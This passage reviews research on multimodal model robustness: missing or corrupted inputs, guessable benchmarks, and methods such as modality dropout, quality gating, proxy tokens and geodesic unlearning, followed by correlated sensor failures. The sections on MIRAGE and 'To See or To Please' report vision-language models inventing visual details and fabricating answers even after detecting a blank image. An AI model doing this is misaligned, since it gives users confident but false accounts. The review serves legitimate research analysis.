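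That experiment tests the quality ratings, but the definition of sabotage depends on the confidence in each label. Zhang and colleagues find that this confidence also departs from accuracy, by amounts that differ between modalities. A modality may therefore look like a saboteur partly because the model reports high confidence for it. The published formula adds a distortion by dividing each confidence by the modality's total. If a query returns only one label, with a confidence of 10, that label has a share of 100% and counts as confident. If it returns 90 for "angry" and 60 for "sad", "angry" has a share of 60% and doesn't count as confident.

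The audit also reports that the right emotion is among the top five labels 72% to 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors are recoverable, but picking five of the seven possible labels at random would include the right one 71% of the time.

A model's stated confidence can stay high even when its inputs don't belong together. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) paired questions with unrelated pictures or answer options, offered "none" as an option, and asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a confidence between 0 and 1. One question asked for the temperature of the air on a cold, rainy day, with the options salty, sour, sweet and none, and the reply was "sour" with a confidence of 1.0. The published examples all have confidences of 0.95 or 1.0, but these few illustrations don't establish an error rate.

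A better test would compare what a model says about how it uses the inputs with what it does. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes such a test. Testers give a model both inputs and ask what it would have answered from each alone, then compare those predictions with its answers in separate runs with only one input. For the emotion audit, testers could instead use labelled clips to measure how often each modality is right at each level of stated confidence, and use those rates to count sabotage.

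### Benchmarks that one input can answer

A tester has to know whether the questions needed the image before drawing conclusions from a high score without it. Madaan and colleagues checked 23 multiple-choice benchmarks by replacing the image, the question or both with those from another example. They kept the original answer options, which can reveal a lot about the right answer. In one case, the picture showed two animals, the options were types of relationship between species, and the replacement question asked where a giraffe was. The model still chose "symbiotic", the right answer to the original question.

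The main results come from majority votes among three Cambrian-1 models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Only four benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V*) appeared to need both the image and the question. With the right question and a wrong image, accuracy was 35 points above chance on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 26 points above chance on GQA, which tests reasoning about photographs. With the right image and a wrong question, accuracy was 41 points above chance on MMBench, a general test of visual skills.

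Even the four exceptions are less clear than their overall scores suggest. On COCO, accuracy on questions about relative location was 54% when only the image was wrong and 32% when both inputs were wrong. On counting questions, accuracy was 4% when only the image was wrong and 22% when both were. These two differences largely cancel in the overall score.

Larger models don't remove the problem, as the accuracies of the smallest and largest models show:

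| Benchmark | Parameters | Both inputs right | Wrong image | Wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 8 billion | 42 | 35 | 29 | 25 |
| MMMU | 34 billion | 49 | 42 | 31 | 26 |
| AI2D | 8 billion | 73 | 56 | 29 | 25 |
| AI2D | 34 billion | 80 | 64 | 31 | 28 |
| MMBench (Chinese) | 8 billion | 76 | 27 | 68 | 23 |
| MMBench (Chinese) | 34 billion | 85 | 35 | 73 | 26 |
| POPE | 8 billion | 88 | 53 | 50 | 51 |
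| POPE | 34 billion | 89 | 53 | 50 | 50 |

On MMMU, a set of college-level problems, the larger model scored 7 points higher than the smaller one with the right image and 7 points higher with a wrong one. On AI2D, the differences were 7 and 8 points. The larger model was therefore better at answering these questions but benefited no more from the right image. The Cambrian-1 models differ in more than size, though. They build on different language models, and the one with 13 billion parameters scored below the smallest on MMMU.

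Newer models of similar size do better than Madaan and colleagues suggest. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, accuracy rose from 24% for the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian model to 32% for Qwen3-VL 8B. Accuracy with a wrong image went from 17% to 16%, so the improvement can't come from guessing better without the image.

A small drop in accuracy without the correct image may be due more to the test questions than to the model's robustness. The three-model vote scored 45% on MMMU when all inputs were correct and 38% when the image was wrong. A tester could report that the model tolerates a failed camera, losing 7 points, when many of the questions could be answered from general knowledge. "How many layers does the Earth have?" needs no picture, so it is sensible for a model to ignore an irrelevant one. Success on such questions doesn't show how the model would perform when the answer is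 in the picture.

A large loss is just as hard to interpret. POPE's questions are about whether an object is present in the image, with balanced "yes" and "no" answers, so the best possible score without the right image is about 50%. A fair test of whether one input can make up for another needs redundant inputs and questions that don't reveal the answer.

### Facts recognised but not combined

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compose and Fuse*, avoid guessable questions by inventing the facts. A model learns that "Bob is curious" from a sentence, synthetic speech or a simple diagram. A typed rule adds that curious people are purple, and the model has to choose the conclusion from four options. The experiment varies how the facts are spread over the modalities, with 1,000 examples per condition. It covers four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters: Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Qwen2.5-Omni,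 MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal. Their average accuracies were:

| Arrangement of the facts | Spread over all three | Text only | Audio only | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact in each modality | 90.7 | 96.4 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| A different sufficient fact in each | 98.7 | 97.0 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
| One deciding fact, the rest irrelevant | 70.3 | 94.5 | 74.7 | 65.3 |
| Three facts, all needed, one in each | 52.0 | 94.6 | 82.4 | 73.2 |

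The test in the first row most closely resembles a working system with a spare input. Adding the same fact as speech and as a diagram lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points compared with text alone, although every input was intact. Baichuan and Phi-4 lost 11.1 and 12.5 points, while the other two models changed by less than a point.

About 16 of the 24 points lost in the third row relative to text come from moving facts into modalities that the models handle less well, and about 8 come from combining modalities. This estimate assumes that the deciding fact appears equally often in each modality, in which case the single-modality scores would predict an average of 78.2%. The last row is better evidence that integration fails, because the combined score is below even the picture-only score for all four models, although the gap for Phi-4 is only 0.9 points.

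Wang and colleagues found that three of the models nearly always identified the facts correctly when asked to do only that. The models also reasoned well from text, so the difficulty lay in identifying facts and reasoning from them at the same time. A two-step prompt, which asks the model to extract every fact and then reason from the extracted facts, substantially improved accuracy for all three models in the arrangement with one deciding fact. For Qwen, spreading attention more evenly in the first four layers of the language model also helped, but the same change in later layers had little effect.

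The two-step prompt turns speech and diagrams into text, so part of its benefit may come from moving the reasoning into the strongest modality. It is also unknown whether the prompt helps when an input is faulty. The clean diagrams and synthetic speech were easy to recognize, so the finding that integration is the main barrier doesn't extend to images taken through a smeared lens. If the first step misread a damaged picture, the second would receive a false statement with no sign of the damage.

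### Which input the model follows

Wang and colleagues also gave each modality a fact that led to a different answer. Baichuan chose the answer from the picture in 49.0% of cases, Qwen chose the audio answer in 44.6%, and MiniCPM and Phi-4 chose the text answer in 49.0% and 46.1%. Baichuan followed pictures most often even though it reasoned worst from them. Because all the facts were equally valid, these rates measure only which input a model follows. The same applies to benchmarks such as MMCD, which pairs images of simple coloured shapes with captions that contradict them (*Beyond Modality Preference*, 2026).

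Testing whether one input can correct another requires conflicting inputs and a known right answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoMM*, built such a test from 4,000 clips in Chinese and English, each with separate emotion labels for the text, the sound, the video and the whole clip. They measured each modality's contribution as its average effect on accuracy over all combinations of inputs. Video accounted for 33.3% of the total contribution when the labels agreed, but 20.8% when at least one conflicted with the overall label.

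Some of this shift may be reasonable, since the text's label agreed with the overall label more often than the audio's or the video's did. But among clips with exactly one misleading modality, the models were right most often when the text was correct, less often when the audio was, and least often when the video was. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of irrelevant video the models have to process. When they masked everything except the person, adding video raised accuracy instead of lowering it, so in that case the model could use the video once the background was removed.

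Misleading words can also appear inside the picture. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) reports results for photographs of places with false text added. Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged 35.2% of them as inconsistent and named the country suggested by the text in 37.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13.9% and followed the text in 56.8%. Both models are well behind current ones, so these rates may not apply to current models.

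*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tests a way to limit the influence of the text by withholding it until the model has reported what is in the image. A later stage chooses the answer. Five models did worse when text leaked into the first stage than when the separation was complete, but Kimi-K2.5 did better. A Qwen3 model that reasons at length before answering still had trouble with conflicts. The separation keeps false text from distorting the model's report of the image, but it does not help if the image is the faulty input.

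### Answers about images that aren't there

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models given no image still justified their answers with visual details, and that these descriptions were not noticeably different from those based on real images. Reading the explanation therefore won't reveal that the details are invented. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had learned patterns in the dataset or seen some test questions in training. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes the hypothesis that the same mechanism also operates when an image is present.

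*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) replaced images with blanks for nine open models and sorted 9,000 model-question pairs by how the model responded. In 47.8% of pairs, the model refused to answer. In 28.1%, it detected the blank, which affected its output, but it still fabricated an answer. In 18.6%, it answered from language alone, and in 5.6% it failed to detect the blank. A better detector would not fix the 28.1%, because the model had already detected the fault and failed to act on it. This failure was more common in larger models within two families, rising from 25.5% to 40.1% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL and from 34.3% to 48.0% between the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2-Vision.

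The newer Qwen3-VL models nearly always refused in that test, but other tests of the same family give the opposite result:

| Test | Image supplied | Response counted | Qwen3-VL result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Quan | Blank | Refusal | 93–98% |
| *OneScene-Bench* (2026) | None | Explicit refusal | 0% (32B) |
| *Seeing without Looking* (2026) | None | Choosing "unknown" | 0% (4B, 8B and 32B) |
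| *Seeing without Looking* | Heavy noise | Choosing "unknown" | 3% (4B), 0% (8B), 81% (32B) |

One explanation is that the model can detect a blank or noisy image, while a prompt with no image looks like an ordinary text question. The tests also differ in their questions and in how a model can decline, so they don't isolate the cause. The refusal rate in one set-up is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another.

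Refusal can also depend on the type of question. When given no images in *OneScene-Bench*, Gemma-4-31B refused to answer 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting objects.

Models can also report content that is missing from an image they received. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests ten models on pictures edited to remove an essential part of an object. The models could identify the objects in the original pictures, yet Qwen 3.5 Flash and GLM 4.6V often reported the removed part as clearly visible. *Seeing without Looking* replaced an object with a different one and asked models whether the original was there. The share of "yes" answers, which should have been zero, ranged from 27% for Qwen3-VL-4B to 63% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A check that only confirms that an image arrived would miss both errors.

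## Trials of methods that make the surviving input count

In many of the experiments so far, the surviving input held information that the classifier did not use. Developers have tried to correct this in five ways: training the classifier with inputs missing, weighting each input by its quality, filling in the missing part, editing a finished model, and changing the training data.

A method that improves accuracy when an input fails may lower it when both inputs work, so a fair trial reports both effects. If the method gains g points when the picture is missing and loses c points when both inputs are intact, it raises average accuracy only if the picture is missing from more than c/(g + c) of clips. For example, a method that gains 8 points and loses 2 raises average accuracy only if the picture is missing from more than a fifth of clips.

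### Training with inputs missing

Modality dropout removes inputs at random during training so that the model learns to work without them. For the clip classifier, the steps are:

1. Take a training clip with its picture and sound.
2. With a set probability, replace one of the two with a blank, but never both.
3. Predict the label from what remains, and compute the loss against the usual label.
4. Adjust the weights and move on to the next clip.

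Dropout counteracts modality dominance. In the earlier example, a fast-learning picture branch left the sound branch with a training signal of 0.047, about a tenth of the 0.5 that a sound-only model would receive. If training blanks the picture in 20% of clips, the signal in those clips returns to 0.5. The average signal is then 0.8 × 0.047 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.138, nearly three times as strong as without dropout.

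The linear model of Kim and Ghosh shows where a cost can come from. Let y = z1 + z2 + 10·z3, where each source carries its own copy of z3, and let the model give both copies the same weight g. Ordinary training sets g to 5. Suppose that training now removes each source from 10% of examples, and that the three parts are independent, with averages of zero and equal variance. The error that depends on g is then proportional to

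0.8·(2g − 10)² + 0.2·(g − 10)²

which is smallest at g = 5.29. When all three parts equal 1, the right answer is 12. The model now predicts 12.6 from both sources and 6.3 from one, instead of 12 and 6. It has become wrong on intact data for a small gain on incomplete data, because its weights can't change when a source disappears. A deep network can do better if it learns to recognise the blank and respond differently.

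Sui and colleagues tested a method similar to dropout, called Dual CE. It computes the loss for every example twice, once with the image and once without, and adds half of the second loss to the first. On SNLI-VE, this raised the cross-attention model's F1 score when the image was missing from 66.35 to 79.92, compared with 81.85 for a text-only model. Retraining therefore closed 88% of the unimodal robustness gap. It closed 91% of a much smaller gap in an OpenCLIP model and 64% in BLIP-2. With both inputs intact, the three models lost 0.94, 1.40 and 0.53 points, respectively. These results show that the same architectures could use most of the previously unused text when trained to do so.

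Plain dropout did well in *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features* (Kim and Riggan, 2026). The models estimate valence (how positive an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is) from videos of faces with sound. Their outputs are numbers rather than labels, and are scored by the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the annotations and 0 for none. The researchers dropped inputs at a rate of 20% and averaged ten runs for each of three video encoders. When the sound was missing, dropout raised the average scores by 0.038, 0.077 and 0.098. When both inputs were intact, it also raised them slightly, but not significantly.

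Training a model on faults improves its handling of only those faults. In *MuteBench*, the dropout rate for a model called Maestro rises from zero to 40% over the first ten passes through the data, and Zheng and colleagues report that this helps within the range covered in training. Similarly, training on blank pictures does not expose a classifier to smeared ones.

### Weighting each input by its quality

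Kim and Riggan's own method adds a gate that estimates the quality of each input:

1. It averages the input's features over the length of the video.
2. A small network turns this average into a score q between 0 and 1.
3. The model multiplies the input's features by q before fusion.
4. During training only, the model also drops the input with probability 0.40 − 0.35q, so a poor input disappears more often than a good one. If both would disappear, it keeps the one with the higher score.

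Nobody tells the gate which inputs are poor. It learns q from the error in the emotion estimates. Kim and Riggan compare it with an energy-based gate, which has no trainable parts and judges an input by the size of its feature vector. The columns name the video encoders:

| Method | ViViT, both inputs | ViViT, no sound | VideoMAE, both inputs | VideoMAE, no sound | I3D, both inputs | I3D, no sound |
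|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.288 | 0.233 | 0.373 | 0.257 | 0.242 | 0.069 |
| Energy-based gate | 0.288 | 0.233 | 0.373 | 0.257 | 0.241 | 0.068 |
| Plain dropout | 0.296 | 0.271 | 0.382 | 0.334 | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| Quality-based dropout | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.397 | 0.350 | 0.288 | 0.159 |
| Quality-based dropout and learned gate | 0.308 | 0.284 | 0.394 | 0.356 | 0.286 | 0.188 |

The energy-based gate by itself gave no benefit under any condition. Kim and Riggan suggest that quality differences in this task are too subtle and too task-dependent for such a simple measure. The last two rows only weakly support their conclusion that learned gating helps. Adding the learned gate to quality-based dropout lowered scores by 0.002 to 0.003 with both inputs and raised them by 0.002, 0.006 and 0.029 without the sound. They did not test the learned gate without dropout.

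The gate looks better in ensembles that combine the predictions of models with different video encoders. Such an ensemble scored 0.472 with the gate and 0.426 without it. But each ensemble uses the best of the ten runs for every encoder and then searches for the best blending weights, so luck affects this comparison more than it affects the averages in the table.

The trial was also a weak test of the gate, because the testers simulated a missing input by setting its features to zero, and they stay zero whatever quality score the gate multiplies them by. A gate could help when an input is noisy or false, as the trained detector in odd-one-out fusion did under attack.

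With the picture missing, the full method scored only 0.032 with ViViT and 0.052 with VideoMAE, but 0.175 with I3D. All three models receive the same sound features, so those features can support a score of at least 0.175, and the first two models fall far short of it. The dropout rule may contribute. If the gate scores the picture at 0.9 and the sound at 0.2, training drops the sound 33% of the time but the picture only 5.7% of the time, because the rule keeps the picture whenever both would have been dropped. The model therefore trains without its weaker input nearly six times as often as without its stronger one.

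### Filling in the missing part

Imputation replaces missing data with an estimate. A diffusion model does this by starting from random noise and refining it step by step into a plausible signal that fits the data still present. Zheng and colleagues tried diffusion-based imputation on PTB-XL, a set of 12-lead heart recordings. Filling gaps within leads improved classification. For filling in whole missing leads, they report a lower AUC in their abstract but little benefit in their introduction. They present the result as a case study, not a general finding about imputation. Still, PTB-XL should suit the method, because its leads share so much information.

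A substitute that a generator predicts from the surviving input adds no new evidence about the label. Let X2 be the sound, Y the label and X̂1 a picture generated from the sound. The information in the two together is

I(X2, X̂1; Y) = I(X2; Y) + I(X̂1; Y | X2)

The last term is zero because, once the sound is known, the generated picture depends only on the generator's random numbers, which are independent of the label.

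A classifier that treats a picture generated from the sound as a real picture will count the same evidence twice. Suppose the sound gives odds of 9:1 for violin, the generator produces a picture of a violin, and the classifier gives such pictures odds of 99:1. Multiplying the odds gives 891:1, or a probability of 99.9%, although the correct probability is still 90%. If the sound suggests the wrong instrument, the classifier will be almost certain of the wrong answer.

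Imputation can still raise accuracy by making the remaining evidence easier to use. The proof also applies to gaps within a lead, so the improvement there can't come from new evidence. It probably comes from making the recording more like a complete one, which the classifier handles better. Because a heartbeat repeats, the rest of a lead is a good basis for filling a short gap. A whole missing lead has to be reconstructed from the other leads, and any error can extend through the entire recording.

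*Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025) avoids generating a picture or a soundtrack and predicts only a summary of it. Its encoders are transformers, which process an input as a list of vectors called tokens, and one of these, the class token, summarises the whole input. The method has four steps:

1. It adds a second summary, the proxy token, to each encoder. The proxy in the sound encoder can draw only on the sound.
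2. Training adjusts this proxy to match the class token of the picture, and the picture's proxy to match the class token of the sound, by reducing the squared difference.
3. Training also drops one input at random, so the classifier practises with proxies.
4. In use, the model adds the two class tokens if both inputs are present. If the picture is missing, the sound's proxy takes the place of the picture's class token.

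Training keeps most of the encoders' weights fixed and adds only small corrections to them. The table compares the method with MLA, the best of five competing methods in most of these tests. With both inputs, the proxy method scored 88.8% on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions, 91.2% on Kinetics-Sounds, and 94.5% on Food-101, which pairs photographs of dishes with text. MLA scored 79.7%, 71.4% and 93.3%.

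| Dataset | Missing input | Proxy tokens, accuracy | Proxy tokens, loss | MLA, accuracy | MLA, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | Video | 67.2 | 21.6 | 59.3 | 20.4 |
| CREMA-D | Audio | 76.2 | 12.6 | 64.9 | 14.8 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Video | 68.3 | 22.9 | 54.7 | 16.7 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Audio | 85.8 | 5.4 | 51.0 | 20.3 |
| Food-101 | Text | 75.7 | 18.8 | 69.6 | 23.7 |
| Food-101 | Image | 85.3 | 9.2 | 86.5 | 6.9 |

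The proxy method was more accurate than MLA in five of the six cases, but it lost less accuracy in only three. On the first two datasets it was 9 and 20 points ahead with nothing missing, so much of its lead must come from better encoders or better training. Comparisons with methods from outside the study also can't separate the effect of the proxies from that of dropout. They do show that the method as a whole can cope with missing inputs while remaining at least as accurate as those methods on intact ones.

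### Editing a finished model

Geodesic Unlearning changes a single layer of a finished model. Sui and colleagues developed it after finding that layers of a jointly trained model had rotated relative to those of a text-only model. They proceed as follows:

1. They train a text-only model of the same architecture as a reference.
2. On development data, they measure how far each candidate layer has rotated and how clearly wrong answers already stand out there. They select the layer with the highest combined score.
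3. They split that layer's weight matrix into its eight strongest directions and a remainder, W = UΣVᵀ + R.
4. They rotate the eight input directions in V three quarters of the way towards those of the reference, and leave U, Σ and R as they were.

The rotation follows a geodesic, the shortest path between the two subspaces, so every angle between them shrinks by the same fraction. An angle of 16° becomes 4°.

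The next table compares the edit with Dual CE and LoRA on SNLI-VE. LoRA here trains a small correction to the same layer, using examples without images. The last column is calculated as if F1 could be averaged like accuracy.

| Model | Method | Gain, image missing | Change, both inputs | Pays if image is missing in more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | Dual CE | 13.57 | −0.94 | 6% of cases |
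| | LoRA | 6.02 | −1.62 | 21% |
| | Geodesic Unlearning | 8.06 | −0.11 | 1% |
| OpenCLIP | Dual CE | 2.16 | −1.40 | 39% |
| | LoRA | 1.03 | −3.66 | 78% |
| | Geodesic Unlearning | 1.43 | −0.97 | 40% |
| BLIP-2 | Dual CE | 4.41 | −0.53 | 11% |
| | LoRA | 0.26 | −0.68 | 72% |
| | Geodesic Unlearning | 0.01 | +0.01 | No real effect |

The edit reduces performance only slightly when both inputs are intact, but Dual CE recovers more when the image is missing. On A-OKVQA, the set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the edit gained 2.13 points without the image and lost 3.39 with it, so it would improve average performance only if the image were missing more than 61% of the time.

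Anyone who applies Geodesic Unlearning has already trained a text-only model, and on SNLI-VE that model beat the edited one in eight of nine architectures. With cross-attention, it led by 7.44 points. A system that can detect a missing image could therefore switch to the text-only model without hurting its performance on complete inputs. The edit makes most sense where there is no room for a second model.

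The edit is more interesting as a test of whether the rotation causes the degradation. Correcting one layer closed anywhere from none to all of the unimodal robustness gap, depending on the model. With the smaller encoders, it closed 52% of the gap in the cross-attention model, 24% in the model that joins embeddings and 3% in the gated model. In the gated model with larger encoders, it closed the whole gap, which was only 3.9 points. In BLIP-2, it closed none.

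Even a large gain does not prove that the rotation caused the damage. In the cross-attention model, LoRA changed the same layer without steering it towards the text-only model and still gained 6.02 points, so more than one kind of correction to that layer can help.

A control experiment raises a further doubt. Sui and colleagues repeated the edit, replacing the geodesic with straight-line interpolation between the same directions, followed by rescaling. For an angle of 16°, the geodesic turns a direction by 12.00° and the straight line turns it by 12.02°. Even at 90°, the largest angle possible, the two differ by only about 4°. Yet the straight-line version scored 66.84 on SNLI-VE, almost the same as the unedited model, while the geodesic version scored 74.41. Such similar edits should not produce such a large gap, especially since Sui and colleagues found that varying the rotation from a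 quarter of the way to all the way made only a moderate difference on IU-XRay. Until someone explains the discrepancy or repeats the result, the evidence that rotation causes the degradation is suggestive at best.

When the image was missing, applying the edit after Dual CE raised the cross-attention model's score only from 79.92 to 80.09. Training on examples without images had apparently already fixed most of the problem that the edit corrects.

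### Adding redundancy to the training data

If redundant information is what lets one input stand in for another, adding more of it should make models more robust. Ryan and colleagues tested this at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their self-captioning method works in four steps:

1. For every training example, estimate how much information about the label is redundant, unique to the image, unique to the text or synergistic.
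2. Select examples in which the image's unique information is the largest part.
3. Have the model that is about to be trained write captions for those images.
4. Add the captions to the text and fine-tune the model on the result.

A perfect caption makes information that was unique to the image redundant by repeating it in text. Because a caption comes from the image, it doesn't add to the total information, and it can repeat whatever is wrong with the image.

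The best-known result comes from a simpler version. The estimates in the first step require a fixed set of labels, so for general question answering Ryan and colleagues skipped the selection and captioned 25% or 50% of all training examples. They then tested the models on HallusionBench, which uses misleading images and questions, and sorted the errors by whether the image, the language or both had induced them. The changes are relative to the same models fine-tuned without captions:

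| Models | Examples captioned | Accuracy | Visually induced errors | Language-induced errors | Mixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM, average of three sizes | 25% | +2.7% | −23.6% | +9.5% | +30.3% |
| | 50% | +4.0% | −38.3% | +15.2% | +42.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, average of two sizes | 25% | +2.4% | −34.4% | +2.9% | +23.1% |
| | 50% | +2.5% | −6.5% | −6.8% | +4.8% |

The 38.3% cut in visually induced errors applies to three small SmolVLM models, with 256 million to 2 billion parameters, trained with captions on half of the examples. Other errors increased. If the three kinds of error had been equally common at the start, the total would have risen by about 7%. The 4.0% gain in accuracy summarizes the benefit better. In the larger LLaVA models, doubling the share of captioned examples shrank the cut from 34.4% to 6.5%, which does not fit a simple rule that more redundancy brings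 more robustness.

Ryan and colleagues also damaged the images and text of GQA, a set of questions about photographs, at five levels of severity. Models trained with captions generally lost a smaller share of their score on intact inputs. They struggled with corrupted text, however, which fits the rise in language-induced errors. Captions teach a model to rely more on its text, so it handles damaged images better and damaged text worse.

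It is less certain that redundancy is the cause. On the Hateful Memes test set, captions from the 2-billion-parameter SmolVLM raised the estimated redundancy by 50%, but random letters raised it by 31%. On the validation set, the captions raised it by 40% and the random letters by 42%. Random letters carry no information about the label, so part of the measured increase must come from the estimator. Captions from a much larger model raised the estimates by 88% and 109%, which is harder to explain this way. A better test would be to fine-tune one model on captions of the right images and another on captions of the wrong ones, since the texts would be equally long for both.

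Performance with intact inputs fell mainly in the smallest models. With half of the examples captioned, the two smallest SmolVLMs did worse on seven of eight general tests, and the 256-million-parameter model's score on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, dropped from 38.4 to 25.3. The three larger models improved on ten of twelve.

Too many captions may also do harm. In a separate test on hate speech, stability under damage tended to improve as the share of captions grew, then collapsed at 100%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that a model needs some examples in which the inputs don't overlap. The size of the collapse is unclear, because they report a relative change of −4.07, but their formula can't give a value below −1 for a score that can't be negative.

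### The simple baseline

*Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) challenges specialised designs as a group. When inputs were missing, they did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

The results of Sui and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their simplest option is to leave the trained model unchanged and give it a null image. They compared this with five published methods: SMIL, which reconstructs the missing features; DyMo, which chooses among recovered versions of the input; Flex-MoE, which uses a bank of stand-ins for missing inputs; MoRA, which adds small trained corrections to the encoders; and OGM-GE, which slows the faster-learning input during training. Across various datasets and architectures, the unchanged model scored higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons with the image missing. The exceptions were SMIL and Flex-MoE on SNLI-VE, which scored 72.20 and 70.74 against the unchanged model's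 66.35.

In defence of some of the methods that did worse, Sui and colleagues point out that many such methods were designed for more than two inputs, with only some examples incomplete. They also tuned their own method on development data, but ran SMIL, Flex-MoE and DyMo largely with default settings. The 22 wins therefore show that specialised methods often fail to transfer to a new task without further work, but not that the methods are ineffective.

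*Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* reports more favourable results. When inputs were missing in both training and testing, its method beat every method it was compared with in all six conditions on Food-101 and MM-IMDb, a set of film posters and synopses. But its margin over the next best method ranged from 9.4 points to 0.2, and the smallest margin was less than the spread between runs. To answer the challenge, a comparison has to keep the same encoders and dropout and remove only the proxies.

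Over ten matched pairs of runs with the cross-attention model, Geodesic Unlearning improved on the unedited model by an average of 3.19 points on Hateful Memes, 1.51 on IU-XRay and 8.09 on SNLI-VE, all statistically significant. On Hateful Memes, however, the edited model scored 60.9, below the 66.7 that calling every meme hateful would score on a balanced set. Dual CE, which only adds a second loss term to ordinary training, recovered more than the edit in all three architectures where Sui and colleagues tried both.

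Plain dropout was just as hard to improve on in the emotion trial. When the sound was missing, it gave between three quarters and four fifths of the improvement that Kim and Riggan got by combining quality-based dropout with the learned gate.

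## Evidence on failures that strike several inputs together

The remedies tried so far all assume that one input survives. None of them can be expected to help much when the picture and the sound both point to the wrong label on the same clip. How often this happens depends on each input's error rate and on how strongly the errors coincide. If the picture alone is wrong with probability p1 and the sound alone with probability p2, then

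P(both wrong) = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

Here φ is the correlation between the two errors. It is zero if the errors are independent, positive if they occur on the same clip more often than they would by chance, and negative if they do so less often.

### Shared errors in a thousand clips

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 clips through a picture-only model, which mislabels 200, and a sound-only model, which mislabels 300. Independence predicts 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60 shared errors, but the tester counts 120:

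| Result | Clips, if errors were independent | Clips, as counted |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 60 | 120 |
| Only the picture wrong | 140 | 80 |
| Only the sound wrong | 240 | 180 |
| Both right | 560 | 620 |

Solving the formula for φ gives (0.12 − 0.06)/√(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.33. This correlation is stronger than it may look, because the highest φ possible with these error rates is 0.76, which would occur if the sound failed on every clip that the picture got wrong.

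Sound alone gives the correct label for 70% of all clips, but for only 80 (40%) of the 200 clips misclassified from the picture alone. The full system's rescue rate can't be much higher than 40% unless the two inputs together contain information that neither contains alone.

Shared errors also make checking for disagreement less reliable. When there are only two labels, two wrong models always agree. If the models' errors were independent, a system that answers only when they agree would give 620 answers, and 60 of them (9.7%) would be wrong. By the tester's counts, it gives 740 answers, and 120 of them (16.2%) are wrong.

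The value of φ matters little when a sensor fails at random. If the camera goes dead on 200 clips for reasons unrelated to their content, the sound model should be right on about 140 of them. If the picture model instead misreads 200 clips because they are hard, the sound model is right on only 80. A dim, crowded club, for example, can hide the player's hands and also drown out the instrument. Most removal experiments take an input away regardless of how hard the example is, so they measure random failures and overestimate how well the other input compensates when hard examples cause the failure.

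*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that redundancy makes hardware much more reliable because physical wear causes independent failures. That reasoning doesn't extend to design faults in software, and a misread clip is more like a design fault than a worn part.

### Redundant information and independent faults

A useful backup input needs both redundant information and independent faults, meaning that a failure of one input doesn't make a failure of the other more likely. Neither property implies the other. Two identical cameras mounted side by side carry almost the same information, but fog can obscure the view of both. A microphone and a thermometer may fail independently, but the thermometer can't replace the microphone for identifying a violin.

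Discussions of sensor redundancy often conflate overlapping information with fault tolerance. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats redundancy as overlapping information, but also states the usual expectation that the other sensors can still perform when one fails. Overlap alone doesn't justify that expectation. The paper also notes that overlapping camera and scanner data from clear days is less necessary to keep. Both sensors are most likely to work on clear days, so overlap measured then is weak evidence of how they will perform in fog.

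Shared failure is most extreme when one input is computed from another. A depth map computed from two camera views, like the captions in the self-captioning method, inherits the errors in its source, such as those caused by mud on a lens.

Failures that strike several inputs together affect how far the results of the single-source attacks on KITTI apply to a real car, because two of the three inputs, the colour image and the stereo depth map, come from cameras. The attacks changed one stored input at a time, so when the colour image was altered, the stereo depth map still came from clean camera views and could help reveal the change.

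On KITTI, two of the three inputs are coupled, and a physical fault in the cameras could spoil both. The scanner would then be the only good input, and the detector might single it out as the one that disagrees. Odd-one-out fusion also has no branch that leaves out two inputs, so every branch would use at least one bad input. Excluding any one or two of the three inputs would take seven branches instead of four, and a detector able to choose among them. Yang, Lin and colleagues assume that several modalities usually don't fail at once, particularly if the physical sensors aren't coupled, and they leave attacks on several inputs to future work.

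### Causes that reach several inputs

A designer can look for dependence before measuring it, by asking what could disturb two inputs at once:

| Common cause | Example | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and weather | Fog dims the camera's view and the scanner's returns | Count joint errors separately for each condition |
| Power, clock or calibration | One supply feeds both sensors, or a knock shifts their shared mount | Fail the shared part, not one sensor |
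| Training data and labels | Neither model has seen an electric violin | Test on recordings from another source |
| Jointly trained encoders | Attention carries a bad picture into the sound features | Damage the picture and measure the change in the sound features |
| An attacker | One object alters what both sensors receive | Attack both inputs together |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, laser scanners and radars by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Several faults apply to all three sensors, including wrong timestamps, lost data packets and a crashed driver program. Calibration drift is especially hard to notice because the system keeps running while the agreement between its sensors slowly worsens.

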